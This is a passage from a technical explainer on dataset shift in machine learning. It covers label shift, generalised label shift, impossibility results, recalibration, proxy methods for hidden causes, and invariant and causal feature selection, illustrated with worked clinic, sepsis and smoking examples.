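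Other methods use a recorded variable to separate the changes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the probability of a disease to change differently at each age, as long as the symptoms of ill and healthy people of a given age stay the same. Suppose an outbreak affects only children, and the cough rates are 80% for ill people and 20% for healthy people at every age. If half of the children and 26% of the adults cough, the usual calculation within each group gives a prevalence of 50% for children and 10% for adults. The ordinary target-shift assumption would fail here if age were one of the model's inputs, because ill patients are now younger than before. The method still requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed within each age group, so smoke would bias its estimates too. Vaz and colleagues had proposed a similar calculation for label proportions that vary with another variable, such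 as the date of a product review.

### Target shift in a learned representation

Generalised label shift, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues proposed in 2020, assumes that target shift holds for some features of the input rather than for the whole input. If R(x) stands for those features,

Q(R(x)|y) = P(R(x)|y)

Vaz and colleagues apply the same condition to a single score and call it weak prior shift. If an analyst knows a suitable R, and its distribution differs enough between the labels, the usual methods give the label proportions in deployment and the probability of each label given R. They give the probability of each label given the full input only if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once R is known.

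R is hard to find. In the smoke example, suppose one candidate records only whether a patient has any cough, and another records only whether the cough is severe. The first gives a prevalence of 50% and the second gives 10%. Each fits its own deployment frequencies perfectly, so an analyst cannot tell from the inputs which candidate is right. Choosing the second requires knowing that smoke causes only mild coughs, and a neural network that searches for features with a good fit does not have that information.

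Tasche suggests that the search for R may be unnecessary. If R retains all the information the input contains about the label, in both training and deployment, then generalised label shift implies factorisable joint shift with the constraint above, and the analyst can run the likelihood algorithm on the original inputs. He expects the condition to hold at least approximately, since people who learn representations try not to lose predictive information. But the stable features may not be the most informative. In training, 18% of patients with a mild cough are ill, compared with 3% of those with no cough. Recording only severe coughs discards this information, so the condition fails. The likelihood algorithm on the original inputs then gives 35%, while the severe coughs alone give the correct 10%.

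### A large test of combined shifts

*RLSbench* tested how well methods for neural networks work when both label proportions and P(X|Y) change. Garg and colleagues formed 56 pairs of training and deployment data from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The data in each pair differed naturally, such as drawings and photographs of the same objects, or tissue images from different hospitals. They then resampled the deployment data to change the label proportions by varying amounts, and trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs to compare 13 methods.

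RLSbench defines relaxed label shift by a limit on how far each class's input distribution may move. It does not check that its datasets satisfy any particular limit, which would be hard to do with finite samples, so its results concern typical benchmark data rather than a defined class of shifts.

Many popular methods did better than ordinary training when label proportions stayed the same, but worse when they changed severely. Domain-adversarial methods do worse because they are designed to learn features that have the same distribution in training and deployment. A classifier that uses such features must flag the same share of patients in both. If it is perfect in training, where 10% are ill, it will flag 10% in an outbreak where 50% are ill, and so miss at least four in five of the ill patients. Garg and colleagues found that severe changes in label proportions also hurt the performance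 of self-training and of methods that adjust a finished model to new inputs.

They then added two steps to the existing methods. During training, they sampled equal numbers from each class, using the model's predictions as labels for the deployment inputs. After training, they estimated the deployment label proportions and adjusted the classifier to them, as under target shift. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they had not. Methods designed for combined shifts, including an importance-weighted one based on generalised label shift, often failed to beat ordinary training and did much worse than older methods with the two added steps.

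These networks date from 2023 or earlier. Two results from 2026, one by Zhang, Batista and Kanhere on adjusted classifiers and one by Li and colleagues on driving photographs, are less encouraging about corrections that assume target shift. The *RLSbench* gains are averages over large simulated changes in label proportions, the conditions that most favour an adjustment.

The cough example shows why the size of each change matters. If the cough rate among healthy patients rises by d and the true prevalence is q, the target-shift estimate is too high by

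(1 − q) · d / 0.60

where 0.60 is the difference between the two cough rates in training. Suppose an outbreak raises the prevalence to 50% and a little smoke raises the healthy cough rate from 20% to 25%. The estimate is then 54%, which is far better than keeping the old figure of 10%. In the heavy smoke with no outbreak, the same formula gives an error of 40 percentage points, and the old figure is exactly right.

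## Why mechanism shifts cannot be corrected from inputs alone

The clinic would have done best to keep its old figure during the heavy smoke, but it could not have learned that from its patients' coughs. If P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can both change, any method that uses labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs also needs an assumption about how they change to be reliable.

### The argument in premises

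1. Even with unlimited data, the two samples determine only P(X, Y) and Q(X).
2. The deployment risk also depends on Q(Y|X). In the importance weight, [Q(x)/P(x)] · [Q(y|x)/P(y|x)], the samples leave the numerator of the second bracket unknown.
3. If nothing restricts the shift, every possible Q(Y|X), multiplied by Q(X), gives a deployment distribution that fits both samples.
4. An algorithm that receives the same samples returns the same model, whichever Q(Y|X) is the true one.

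So no algorithm does well under every Q(Y|X). In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, a prediction that is right without the swap is wrong with it. Any model's error rates with and without the swap therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

One can object to the third premise, since nobody expects a hospital's diagnoses to reverse. If an analyst knows that the probability of illness has changed by at most five percentage points for any input, the weighted estimate of a model's error rate is off by at most five points. But the analyst has to get this limit from knowledge of the setting, because the two samples are consistent with both large and small changes.

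Whether a mechanism shift can be detected from the inputs also depends on the causal direction. If gardeners start to wear sunscreen, they burn less often, but the inputs (skin type and hours outdoors) stay the same, so the shift cannot be detected from them. In anticausal prediction, where the label causes the inputs, a mechanism shift changes P(X|Y) and usually affects Q(X), but other changes could affect Q(X) in the same way.

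With enough restrictions on how the mechanism can change, the inputs alone can be enough to correct for the shift. Suppose the clinic knows that smoke changes the cough rate only among healthy patients, so 80% of sick patients still cough, and that the prevalence is still 10%. If half of all patients cough, the cough rate among healthy patients must be (0.50 − 0.10 × 0.80)/0.90 = 46.7%, and the clinic can complete the table without new diagnoses.

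### What the impossibility theorems add

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that learning can fail even when P(Y|X) stays fixed. It considers three assumptions: the training and deployment inputs have similar distributions, some classifier in the model class has low error on both populations, and the shift is covariate shift. If either of the first two does not hold, the other two do not guarantee success for any algorithm that has no deployment labels.

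Suppose the even-numbered houses on a street stand by a river and all flood, while the odd-numbered ones stand uphill and never do. A team trains on the even side and deploys on the odd side, using rules that split the street at one house number. This is covariate shift, because no house's label changes. The rules can also barely separate the two sets of inputs, since any stretch of the street has about as many odd houses as even ones. But the best rule in training, that every house floods, is wrong for every house in deployment, and no rule in the class works on both sides.

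Suppose instead that houses numbered above 150 flood, on both sides of the street, and the team trains only on houses 1 to 100. One rule fits the whole street perfectly, but the team cannot learn its cutoff from the training labels. Both examples lack overlap, so importance weighting could not help either.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates these results and notes that the error can exceed 50% with high probability even when covariate shift holds and the input distributions are close. Ben David and colleagues also prove that some pairs of tasks cannot be distinguished using the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly harms it on the other. The clinic's referrals, outbreak and smoke were a small example of the same problem.

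### Matching inputs in a learned representation

Domain-adversarial methods, which make the features of training and deployment inputs match, rest on a bound of the following form, which holds up to a term for sampling error:

deployment error ≤ training error + distance between the input distributions + λ

Here λ is the lowest total error that any one classifier in the class achieves on the two populations. The methods reduce the first two terms and assume that λ stays small. This assumption cannot be checked from inputs alone, because λ depends on deployment labels.

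Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case in which a representation raises λ from 0 to 1. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that assigns label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. The representation adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the deployment inputs. Both become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly, but label 1 now belongs to the upper half in training and the lower half in deployment. Any classifier that uses this representation has training and deployment error rates that add up to 100%, so reducing its training error increases its deployment error by the same amount.

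A different representation, which replaces each deployment input x with 2 − x, would have worked. It also matches the inputs exactly, and it puts label 1 in the upper half in both populations. The two representations have the same training error and match the inputs equally well, so no amount of unlabelled data can help us choose the right one.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general limit:

training error + deployment error ≥ ½ · (d(labels) − d(features))²

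The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. Each d is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the features match perfectly and the prevalence rises from 10% to 50%, the two errors must total at least 7%. This bound is loose, because a classifier using matched features flags the same share of patients in both populations, so its errors must total at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest, since in their own example it gives 0% when the true total is 100%.

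The experiments used three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In four pairings, accuracy on the deployment images rose during the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy kept improving, so a team without deployment labels would not know when to stop training. The decline fits the theory, but the images also differed in style, so unequal label frequencies may not explain all of it.

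### Recalibrating a hospital's monitors

The hypothetical sepsis model lost accuracy because the second hospital used different monitors. To see why weighting did not help, suppose the model uses a single score calculated from vital signs. At the first hospital, half of the patients have sepsis. Scores follow a bell curve with variance 1, centred on +1 for patients with sepsis and on −1 for the others, so

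P(sepsis | score x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

and a patient with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of sepsis. The second hospital's patients are the same in every respect, but its monitors raise each score by 0.5. A patient who scores 0 there would have scored −0.5 at the first hospital, and has a 27% chance of sepsis.

Weighting by inputs gives septic and non-septic training patients with the same score the same weight, so the chance of sepsis at a score of 0 stays at 50%. Recalibration changes the score instead, and it requires paired readings but no diagnoses. Staff can connect some patients to both kinds of monitor, find the difference of 0.5 and subtract it, which makes the original model correct again.

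The original rule, which flags scores above 0, has a 19% error rate at the second hospital. Recalibration reduces it to 16%, the same as at the first hospital. If an analyst instead attributed the higher average score to a prevalence of 75% and adjusted the model for that, the error rate would rise to 27%.

Sometimes an error can be corrected without paired readings if its form is known. Butler and colleagues give the example of electroencephalography, which records electrical activity in the brain. The reference voltage drifts, but it shifts the readings from nearby regions by similar amounts, so subtracting neighbouring readings from each other removes most of the error, whatever its size.

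Recalibration cannot restore information that the new measurement did not capture. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used with less accurate self-reported figures. Subtracting the average error would leave each patient's individual error in place. If developers know how large those errors usually are, they can add similar errors to the training data and retrain, but the new model will be less accurate than the old one was in the clinic.

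### Changes of location and scale

Without paired readings, the analyst must work from the distribution of scores. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* assumes that P(X|Y) changes only in location and scale, meaning that each class's inputs may be shifted by an offset and stretched by a factor. The method fits the offsets, factors and label weights together so that the distribution of the transformed and reweighted training inputs matches that of the deployment inputs.

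The sepsis scores show how this can work. With prevalence p and a common offset b,

average score = 2p − 1 + b

variance = 1 + 4p(1 − p)

An offset of 0.5 and a rise in prevalence to 75% both give an average of 0.5, so the average alone cannot separate the two explanations. They can be distinguished by the variance, because an offset moves every score equally and leaves the variance at 2, while the change in prevalence reduces it to 1.75.

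| Second hospital | Average score | Variance | Skew (third central moment) | Chance of sepsis at a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Monitors read 0.5 high | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 27% |
| Prevalence is 75% | 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 75% |
| Monitors read 0.5 high and are less noisy | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 21% |

The difference in variance is small. With 100 patients, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 0.24, so the analyst could easily choose the wrong explanation. With 1,000 patients the standard error is 0.08.

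In the last row, the assumed change is too simple. The new monitors read high but also reduce the variance within each class to 0.75. An analyst who allows only for an offset, and looks only at the average and variance, will find a perfect fit at a prevalence of 75% and estimate a 75% chance of sepsis at a score of 0, instead of 21%. Checking the skew would reveal the mistake. In general, the analyst needs another feature of the distribution to estimate each additional kind of change.

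If each class's scores can move separately, even the whole distribution of scores may not be enough to distinguish that movement from a change in prevalence. Suppose septic patients' scores moved from +1 to −1, other patients' scores moved from −1 to +1, and prevalence fell to 25%. The scores would have exactly the same distribution as if nothing had moved and prevalence had risen to 75%. The analyst can reasonably prefer the explanation with less movement, but not on the basis of the scores. The assumption that each class's distribution changes only in position also fails when wildfire smoke affects only some healthy patients, because the shape of that class's distribution changes too.

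### A fixed function with different noise

The less noisy monitors are an example of a shift that Schölkopf and colleagues consider, in which an effect equals a fixed function of its cause plus independent noise, and the distribution of the noise changes. For a label that causes the input,

X = φ(Y) + N

In the sepsis example, φ is +1 for patients with sepsis and −1 for the others. To find the new P(Y|X), the analyst first decides whether the label frequencies or the noise has changed and then, if it was the noise, works out its new distribution.

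For the first step, they propose looking at the Fourier transform of the inputs, which is the average of e^(itX) at each frequency t. The Fourier transform of a sum of independent parts is the product of their transforms, so wherever one part's transform is zero, the product is zero too. At the first hospital, the transform of the scores is

cos(t) · e^(−t²/2)

The cosine comes from the two equally common classes and is zero at t = π/2. Different noise changes only the second factor, so the zero remains. If prevalence rises to 75%, the zero disappears, and the transform has a magnitude of about 0.15 at t = π/2. With 1,000 patients, the sampling error is about 0.03, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart.

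The second step, deconvolution, divides the transform of the deployment scores by the transform of φ(Y) to get the transform of the new noise. Bayes' rule then gives the new chance of sepsis for each score. For the less noisy monitors, this gives the correct chance of 21% at a score of 0.

This works only if φ has stayed the same and the label frequencies and the noise have not both changed. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a second approach for Gaussian noise, which removes the widest Gaussian that still leaves a valid distribution. With two classes, this leaves two spikes whose heights are the label frequencies. The approach can therefore handle both changes at once, but only if the noise is exactly Gaussian. Deconvolution also magnifies sampling errors wherever it divides by a number close to zero. Schölkopf and colleagues call their proposals for the first step "rough ideas" and do not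 test them on data.

In causal prediction, where Y = φ(X) + N, the inputs contain no information about the noise, so the same calculation needs a sample of deployment labels. These labels need not be matched to inputs, so totals from a health authority might be enough.

### Hidden causes with recorded proxies

In the earlier smoking example, increasing the proportion of patients who smoke from one third to two thirds raised the share of coughing patients who were ill from 25% to 32%. No mechanism changed, but an analyst who cannot see who smokes faces the same problem as if a mechanism had changed.

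The simplest case is one where the training records include smoking but the deployment records do not. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the formula

Q(y|x) ∝ Σ P(y|x, u) · P(u|x) · Q(u)/P(u), summed over the groups u

where ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results to sum to 1. The only unknown is Q(u)/P(u), and the methods for target shift can estimate it, with the group in place of the label. In training, 50% of smokers and 21.5% of non-smokers cough. If 40.5% of deployment patients cough, two thirds of them must smoke. The ratio is then 2 for smokers and 0.5 for non-smokers, and the formula gives the correct 32%.

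If nobody recorded smoking at all, the method needs two other variables in the training data. One is a proxy, which depends only on the hidden group. The other is a concept, which accounts for the whole relation between input and label within each group. In Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' hospital example, the proxy for income is the region where a patient lives, and the concept is a doctor's summary of whether an infection is present and has spread.

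Among patients with the same concept, the input and the proxy are related only through the hidden group. Selecting those with a particular label multiplies each group's share by P(y|c, u), the probability of that label given the concept and the group. Comparing the table of inputs and proxies before and after this selection gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are these probabilities, one for each group. The groups don't need names because the formula sums over all of them. The number of groups must be known and no greater than the number of values of the input or of the proxy, and the label's probability must differ between groups.

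Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid reconstructing the groups, but they need the proxy in deployment too. Suppose 70% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry a lighter, whatever their health. Among coughing patients, the share who carry a lighter and the share who are ill both depend only on the share who smoke, so plotting the first two against each other, with one point per hospital, gives a straight line.

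| Coughing patients | Carry a lighter | Are ill |
|---|---|---|
| First training hospital (33% of all patients smoke) | 47% | 25% |
| Second training hospital (10% smoke) | 30% | 17% |
| Deployment hospital (67% smoke) | 61% | 32%, from the line |

The two training hospitals fix the line, and the lighters at the deployment hospital show where on the line it lies. Nobody has to know who smokes. In general, the method finds a bridge function h such that

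Q(ill | x) = Σ h(w, x) · Q(w|x), summed over the proxy's values w

Among coughing patients in this example, h is 0.51 for those with a lighter and 0.02 for those without. There must be at least as many training hospitals as hidden groups, and at least as many proxy values as hidden groups. If concepts are available in both training and deployment, one training hospital is enough.

A proxy can be too coarse to reveal a shift. If light and heavy smokers carry lighters equally often, data on lighters cannot reveal a change in the mix of the two. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) treats such groups as a single class and shows that the deployment prediction can still be unique if the training populations mix the classes in sufficiently different ways. The proof also assumes that any hidden variation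 relevant to the label appears as a difference between the classes. This assumption fails if heavy smokers fall ill more often than light smokers and their share rises. Rahiminasab and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested directly.

A continuous hidden cause, such as the number of cigarettes smoked per day, is even harder to correct for. Tsai and colleagues construct a case in which a bridge function fits every training population but fails on the next one, however many training populations there are. In their experiments, the method still worked well with a continuous cause and only two training populations, so the failure may be uncommon when the relations are smooth.

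When no proxy is available, the inputs can sometimes serve as one. Reddy and colleagues simulate populations in which the label rises with the input within each population, but a model trained on the pooled data learns the opposite trend. Adding each population's mean, spread and quantiles as inputs corrects the direction, because these statistics reflect the hidden cause. A recorded variable informative about the hidden cause improves the predictions further.

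All these methods assume that only the mix of hidden groups changes, so they would be invalid if new monitors changed the readings within each group.

### Learned priors over changing mechanisms

Another approach replaces a fixed assumption with a probability distribution over possible shifts. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on about 30 million synthetic datasets. Each dataset comes from a random causal model in which a few causal links strengthen or weaken over time. A second random causal model, which takes the date as input, determines these changes. The network receives labelled examples from earlier periods and learns to predict labels in later ones. After training, it can make predictions on a new dataset without further fitting.

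The network approximates a Bayesian prediction, with the synthetic datasets serving as the prior. The impossibility argument still applies. The prior gives each possible Q(Y|X) a probability, so the predictions should be good on average over shifts like the simulated ones, with no guarantee for any other. The network also needs labels from several dated periods, which the clinic didn't have. These labels may show a trend that the network can extend, and it does not use the deployment inputs to infer what has changed.

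Helli and colleagues tested the network on eight synthetic and ten real datasets. The table compares it with the strongest alternative on later periods.

| | Synthetic data, best alternative | Synthetic data, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Real data, best alternative | Real data, Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| ROC AUC (how well it ranks cases) | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
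| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

On real data, the network ranked cases hardly any better than the best alternative, and most of its benefit came from better-calibrated probabilities. Helli and colleagues attribute the larger gains on synthetic data partly to stronger shifts there, and note that real shifts are often more complex and harder to extrapolate.

What such a network can learn depends on what its simulated shifts alter. Helli and colleagues choose the label and the changing links at random, so the label's own mechanism sometimes changes. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines up to four related populations in each synthetic task. It simulates covariate, target and conditional shift by resampling, and also intervenes on variables other than the label, so the label's own mechanism never changes. This leaves out cases like the gardeners' sunscreen. Each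 task also includes labelled examples from every population the network must predict for, so the network is never trained to predict for a population without labels. TAFFY ranked first on average in all 11 collections of benchmarks, but these results are weak evidence of how it would perform in deployment under an unseen shift.

The name given to a simulated shift can also mislead. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) uses the term "covariate shift" when its generator rescales and moves some inputs in the rows where the network must predict. If the generator calculates the labels before that step, the same input value no longer has the same relationship to the label, and the simulation resembles the hospital's new monitors instead.

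*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) objects that nobody can inspect or edit the prior in Drift-Resilient TabPFN for a particular input. A hospital that knows its new monitors read 0.5 high cannot directly enter that fact. The paper instead proposes using a simpler model and extracting prior beliefs about each of its coefficients from a language model. An expert can read these beliefs.

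## Predicting from features whose relation to the label is stable

Correcting for a mechanism shift requires knowing how the mechanism changed. An alternative is to leave out the inputs that the change affects and predict from the rest, as Butler and colleagues suggested when they dropped the donepezil prescription from the dementia model and kept the blood or spinal-fluid marker. The remaining inputs should form an invariant feature set, which is a subset S of the inputs with

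Q(Y | X_S) = P(Y | X_S)

This assumption is weaker than covariate shift, as Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. Covariate shift is the special case in which the set contains every input. An analyst who knows a smaller invariant set can still use importance weighting, with weights based only on the inputs in that set.

### The separation test

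Any set of inputs that d-separates the label from the domain node D qualifies. Consider a linear example:

X1 := N1

Y := X1 + N2

X2 := γ · Y + N3

The three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In training γ is 1, but it may differ in deployment, so D has an arrow into X2. The only path from D to Y is D → X2 ← Y, where X2 is a collider. This path is blocked when a model uses only X1 and opens when the model also uses X2.

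In training, X1 and X2 are equally accurate guides to Y, and their errors are independent. The best prediction is therefore their average, (X1 + X2)/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for X1 alone. If γ changes to −1 in deployment, the average misses Y by

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = X1 + 1.5 · N2 − 0.5 · N3

and the mean squared error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5.

| Inputs used | Separate Y from D? | Error in training | Error if the sign flips |
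|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| X1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | No | 0.67 | 6 |
| X1 and X2 | No | 0.5 | 3.5 |

After the flip, using both inputs is worse than ignoring the inputs and always predicting the average. But if nothing changes, the stable predictor has twice the error. An analyst who knew that γ would be either 1 or −1 should use both inputs if the chance of a flip is below one in six. Smaller changes also favour using both. The error with both inputs is

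((1 − γ)² + (2 − γ)² + 1) / 4

which stays below 1 as long as γ is between 0.38 and 2.62. The link between Y and X2 can thus lose 60% of its strength before the stable predictor becomes the better choice.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that, among all predictors, the stable predictor based on an invariant set X_S has the smallest worst-case error over all deployment distributions that keep Q(Y|X_S) fixed. The proof pairs each such distribution with another that has the same joint distribution of X_S and Y, but in which the other inputs are pure noise. No predictor has lower error than the stable one on this second distribution, and the stable one has the same error on both.

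They also compare average errors in a model like the one above, where γ varies randomly around zero across populations. Pooling the training data and using every input gives a higher average error on new populations than using the invariant set. With only a few training populations, their values of γ do not average exactly zero, so the pooled model learns a relation that does not hold on average in new populations. With very many training populations, pooling would do at least as well on average, because the pooled data would resemble the mixture of new populations.

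An invariant set can include inputs that are not causes of Y. Suppose a third input, X3, is also Y plus noise of variance 1, but D has no arrow into it. Predicting from X1 and X3 gives an error of 0.5 whether or not γ changes sign. Conversely, the recorded causes of Y are not an invariant set if D has an arrow into Y or if an unrecorded cause of Y becomes more common.

### Transportability

The separation test determines whether a predictor can be used unchanged in a new population. More generally, we may be able to work out a relation in the new population by combining parts learned in each population. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) call such a relation transportable if the graph and the data from both populations determine it uniquely, whatever the numbers in the structural equations.

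Consider their Los Angeles trial again, but with age recorded in both cities and New Yorkers older on average. Age, Z, separates the outcome from the domain node once the treatment has been assigned at random, so the effect at each age is the same in both cities. The formula is

Q(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · Q(z), summed over all ages z

The effect in each age group comes from the trial, and the share of people in each group comes from New York's population records. If the treatment raises recovery by 30 percentage points in younger people and 10 in older people, and younger people make up 60% of the population in Los Angeles but 40% in New York, the average effect is 22 points in Los Angeles and 18 in New York.

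The right formula depends on which variable D's arrow points to. Pearl and Bareinboim also consider a biological marker that the treatment changes and that affects the outcome. If the cities differ in how strongly people's markers respond to treatment, the weights must be Q(z|x), the marker's distribution among New Yorkers who received treatment x. If D points directly to the outcome and an unrecorded variable affects both treatment and outcome, no formula exists.

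*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) applies the same reasoning to prediction. It distinguishes pruning, which drops inputs, from surgery, which removes a changing mechanism from the calculation. Suppose a model predicts an illness from whether a patient has a fever and whether they were given a fever-reducing drug. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with the illness, but how selectively they do so varies between hospitals. The graph has the arrows illness → drug ← D, and both the illness and the drug affect fever. Pruning leaves the model with no inputs, because it has to drop fever as well as the drug. Fever is an effect of the drug, so conditioning on fever also opens the path from D to the illness.

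Surgery keeps both inputs but treats the drug as if someone had assigned it:

P(ill | do(drug), fever) = P(ill) · P(fever | ill, drug) / Σ P(y) · P(fever | y, drug), summed over ill and healthy

Suppose that 10% of patients are ill and that, while taking the drug, 40% of ill patients and 5% of healthy patients have a fever. The formula then gives a patient with a fever who takes the drug a 47% chance of illness. If the training hospital gives the drug to 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, an ordinary model estimates 89%, because the prescription is a sign of illness there. At a hospital that gives the drug to half of all patients, ill or not, 47% is correct. At the training hospital 47% is too low, so the formula is less accurate there than the ordinary model. The formula also depends on the graph being correct, because a hidden common cause of the drug and the fever would make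 it wrong.

### Searching across several environments

Without a reliable graph, an analyst can look for stable inputs by comparing several environments, which are labelled training populations from, for example, different hospitals or years. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues proposed in 2016, tests for every subset of the inputs whether the label's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments. It keeps only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. Under the method's assumptions, these inputs are causes of the label.

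Suppose γ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in another.

| Inputs used | Best prediction, γ = 1 | Error | Best prediction, γ = 0.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | X1 | 1 | X1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.67 · X2 | 0.67 | 0.67 · X2 | 1.33 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 · X1 + 0.5 · X2 | 0.5 | 0.8 · X1 + 0.4 · X2 | 0.8 |

X1 passes the test. The set of both inputs fails because the coefficients differ, and X2 alone fails because its error doubles. But the empty set also passes, since Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the method conservatively returns no causes. If the spread of X1 also differed between the environments, the empty set would fail and the method would return X1. For prediction, the analyst can choose the most accurate set that passes, which is X1 in both cases.

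Testing every subset quickly becomes impractical, since 25 inputs have more than 33 million subsets. In images, the stable features may not be individual inputs. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns a representation of the input instead of selecting a subset of inputs. The same final predictor, applied to this representation, must be the best one in every environment. Among the representations that meet this condition, IRM aims for the one with the lowest training error.

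The table shows how this can fail with few environments. The best prediction from X2 alone is 0.67 · X2 in both environments, so X2 meets IRM's condition just as X1 does. With equal amounts of data from each, the average error is 1 for either input, so IRM does not favor X1. With more data from the first environment, IRM would select X2, whose error rises to 6 if the sign flips. A third environment with any other value of γ would rule X2 out.

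Risk extrapolation (REx), a related method, penalises differences in error between environments, which rules out predicting from X2 alone. But the prediction X1 + 0.67 · X2 has an error of exactly 1 in both environments, the same as X1 alone, and its error rises to 3.67 after a flip.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2021 that IRM has this problem more generally. In their linear classification model, if there are no more environments than unstable features, a classifier that relies on unstable features can meet IRM's condition and have a lower training error than the stable classifier. The number of environments needed depends on the model (the example above needs three), but an image can have thousands of unstable features, and few projects have data from thousands of hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed that, for nonlinear models, IRM can fail badly when deployment data differ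 enough from the training data, which is the situation it was designed for.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, list conditions that would guarantee successful domain generalization. One is that the training environments together cover every combination of stable and unstable factors. They conclude that nobody can verify such conditions with a limited number of environments. They also argue that methods that enforce stability can discard useful stable information, and that this helps explain why these methods do not consistently beat ordinary training.

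Even with many training environments, the search only shows that a set of features had a stable relation to the label in those environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that stability in deployment is a separate assumption, which training data cannot test. A small labelled sample from deployment would help choose among the candidate sets.

### When the label is the cause

In anticausal prediction, an outbreak changes the prevalence of the label directly, so the causal graph has an arrow from D to Y. No set of inputs can block that arrow, so there is generally no invariant feature set. The analyst can instead look for inputs whose distribution given the label is stable, meaning that Y separates them from D, and then correct for the new prevalence as under target shift.

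Labelled data from several environments can show the clinic whether to rely on all coughs or only on severe ones when there is smoke. Suppose it has labelled records from one clinic with clear air and one with smoke. Among healthy patients, 15% have a mild cough in clear air and 42% in smoke. At both clinics, 5% of healthy patients and 50% of ill patients have a severe cough. The analyst can therefore use severe coughs as a feature and drop mild ones. If 18.5% of patients at a third clinic have a severe cough, the prevalence there is (0.185 − 0.05)/0.45 = 30%, however much smoke there is, provided that smoke never causes severe coughs.

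### A test on 16 datasets

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether causal features help in practice. They used 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models on some groups, such as people in certain regions or with certain types of insurance, and tested them on those groups and on a group left out of training.

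For each task, they sorted the inputs using published research. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. A wider set of "arguably causal" inputs also included those that plausibly affect the label and those where cause and effect may run both ways. For diabetes, the causal inputs include sex, education and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

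In all 16 tasks, models that used all inputs had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, on both the training groups and the new one. The drop in accuracy from the training groups to the new one was no smaller with causal inputs than with all inputs, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger. In all five tasks with anticausal inputs, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new group, although models that used only anticausal inputs did very badly on that group in two of these tasks.

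Algorithms designed to find stable relations did no better. In the eight tasks with enough environments, none of IRM, REx and three related methods improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. This is unsurprising because the method returns nothing if the empty set passes its invariance test or if hidden causes make every set fail.

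The comparison with the strictly causal inputs is of limited use because, in seven tasks, models with these inputs did little more than predict the more common label. For hospital mortality, only 5 of 7,491 inputs counted as causal. The arguably causal inputs are a fairer test. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with these inputs was statistically indistinguishable from the drop with all inputs. These results suggest that choosing causal inputs did not make the models more stable, but they don't suggest that it made them less stable.

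Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of inputs for each task. Only a few did significantly better on the new group than the full set, all in a task that predicts whether students will answer a question correctly. Those few all left out the skill that the question tests, which is clearly a cause of the answer. The random subsets make it less likely that misclassified inputs explain the main result, though 500 is a tiny share of the possible subsets in most tasks.

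They question how often the theory's assumptions hold, not the theory itself. They note that mechanisms may differ between places, citing research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. They also suggest that using all inputs succeeds because the groups may be reweighted versions of one another. If the weights depend only on the inputs, this is covariate shift, so the full set of inputs is itself invariant and dropping any of them only loses information.

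### Hidden causes as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues instead attribute the shift to changes in hidden common causes of the inputs and the label. An input that does not cause the label can then help predict it by providing information about those hidden causes.

In the earlier smoking example, a model that uses only the cough underestimates the rate of illness among coughing patients by 7 percentage points after smoking becomes more common. A model that also uses whether each patient carries a lighter underestimates the rate by only 5 points, because the increase in lighters reflects the increase in smokers.
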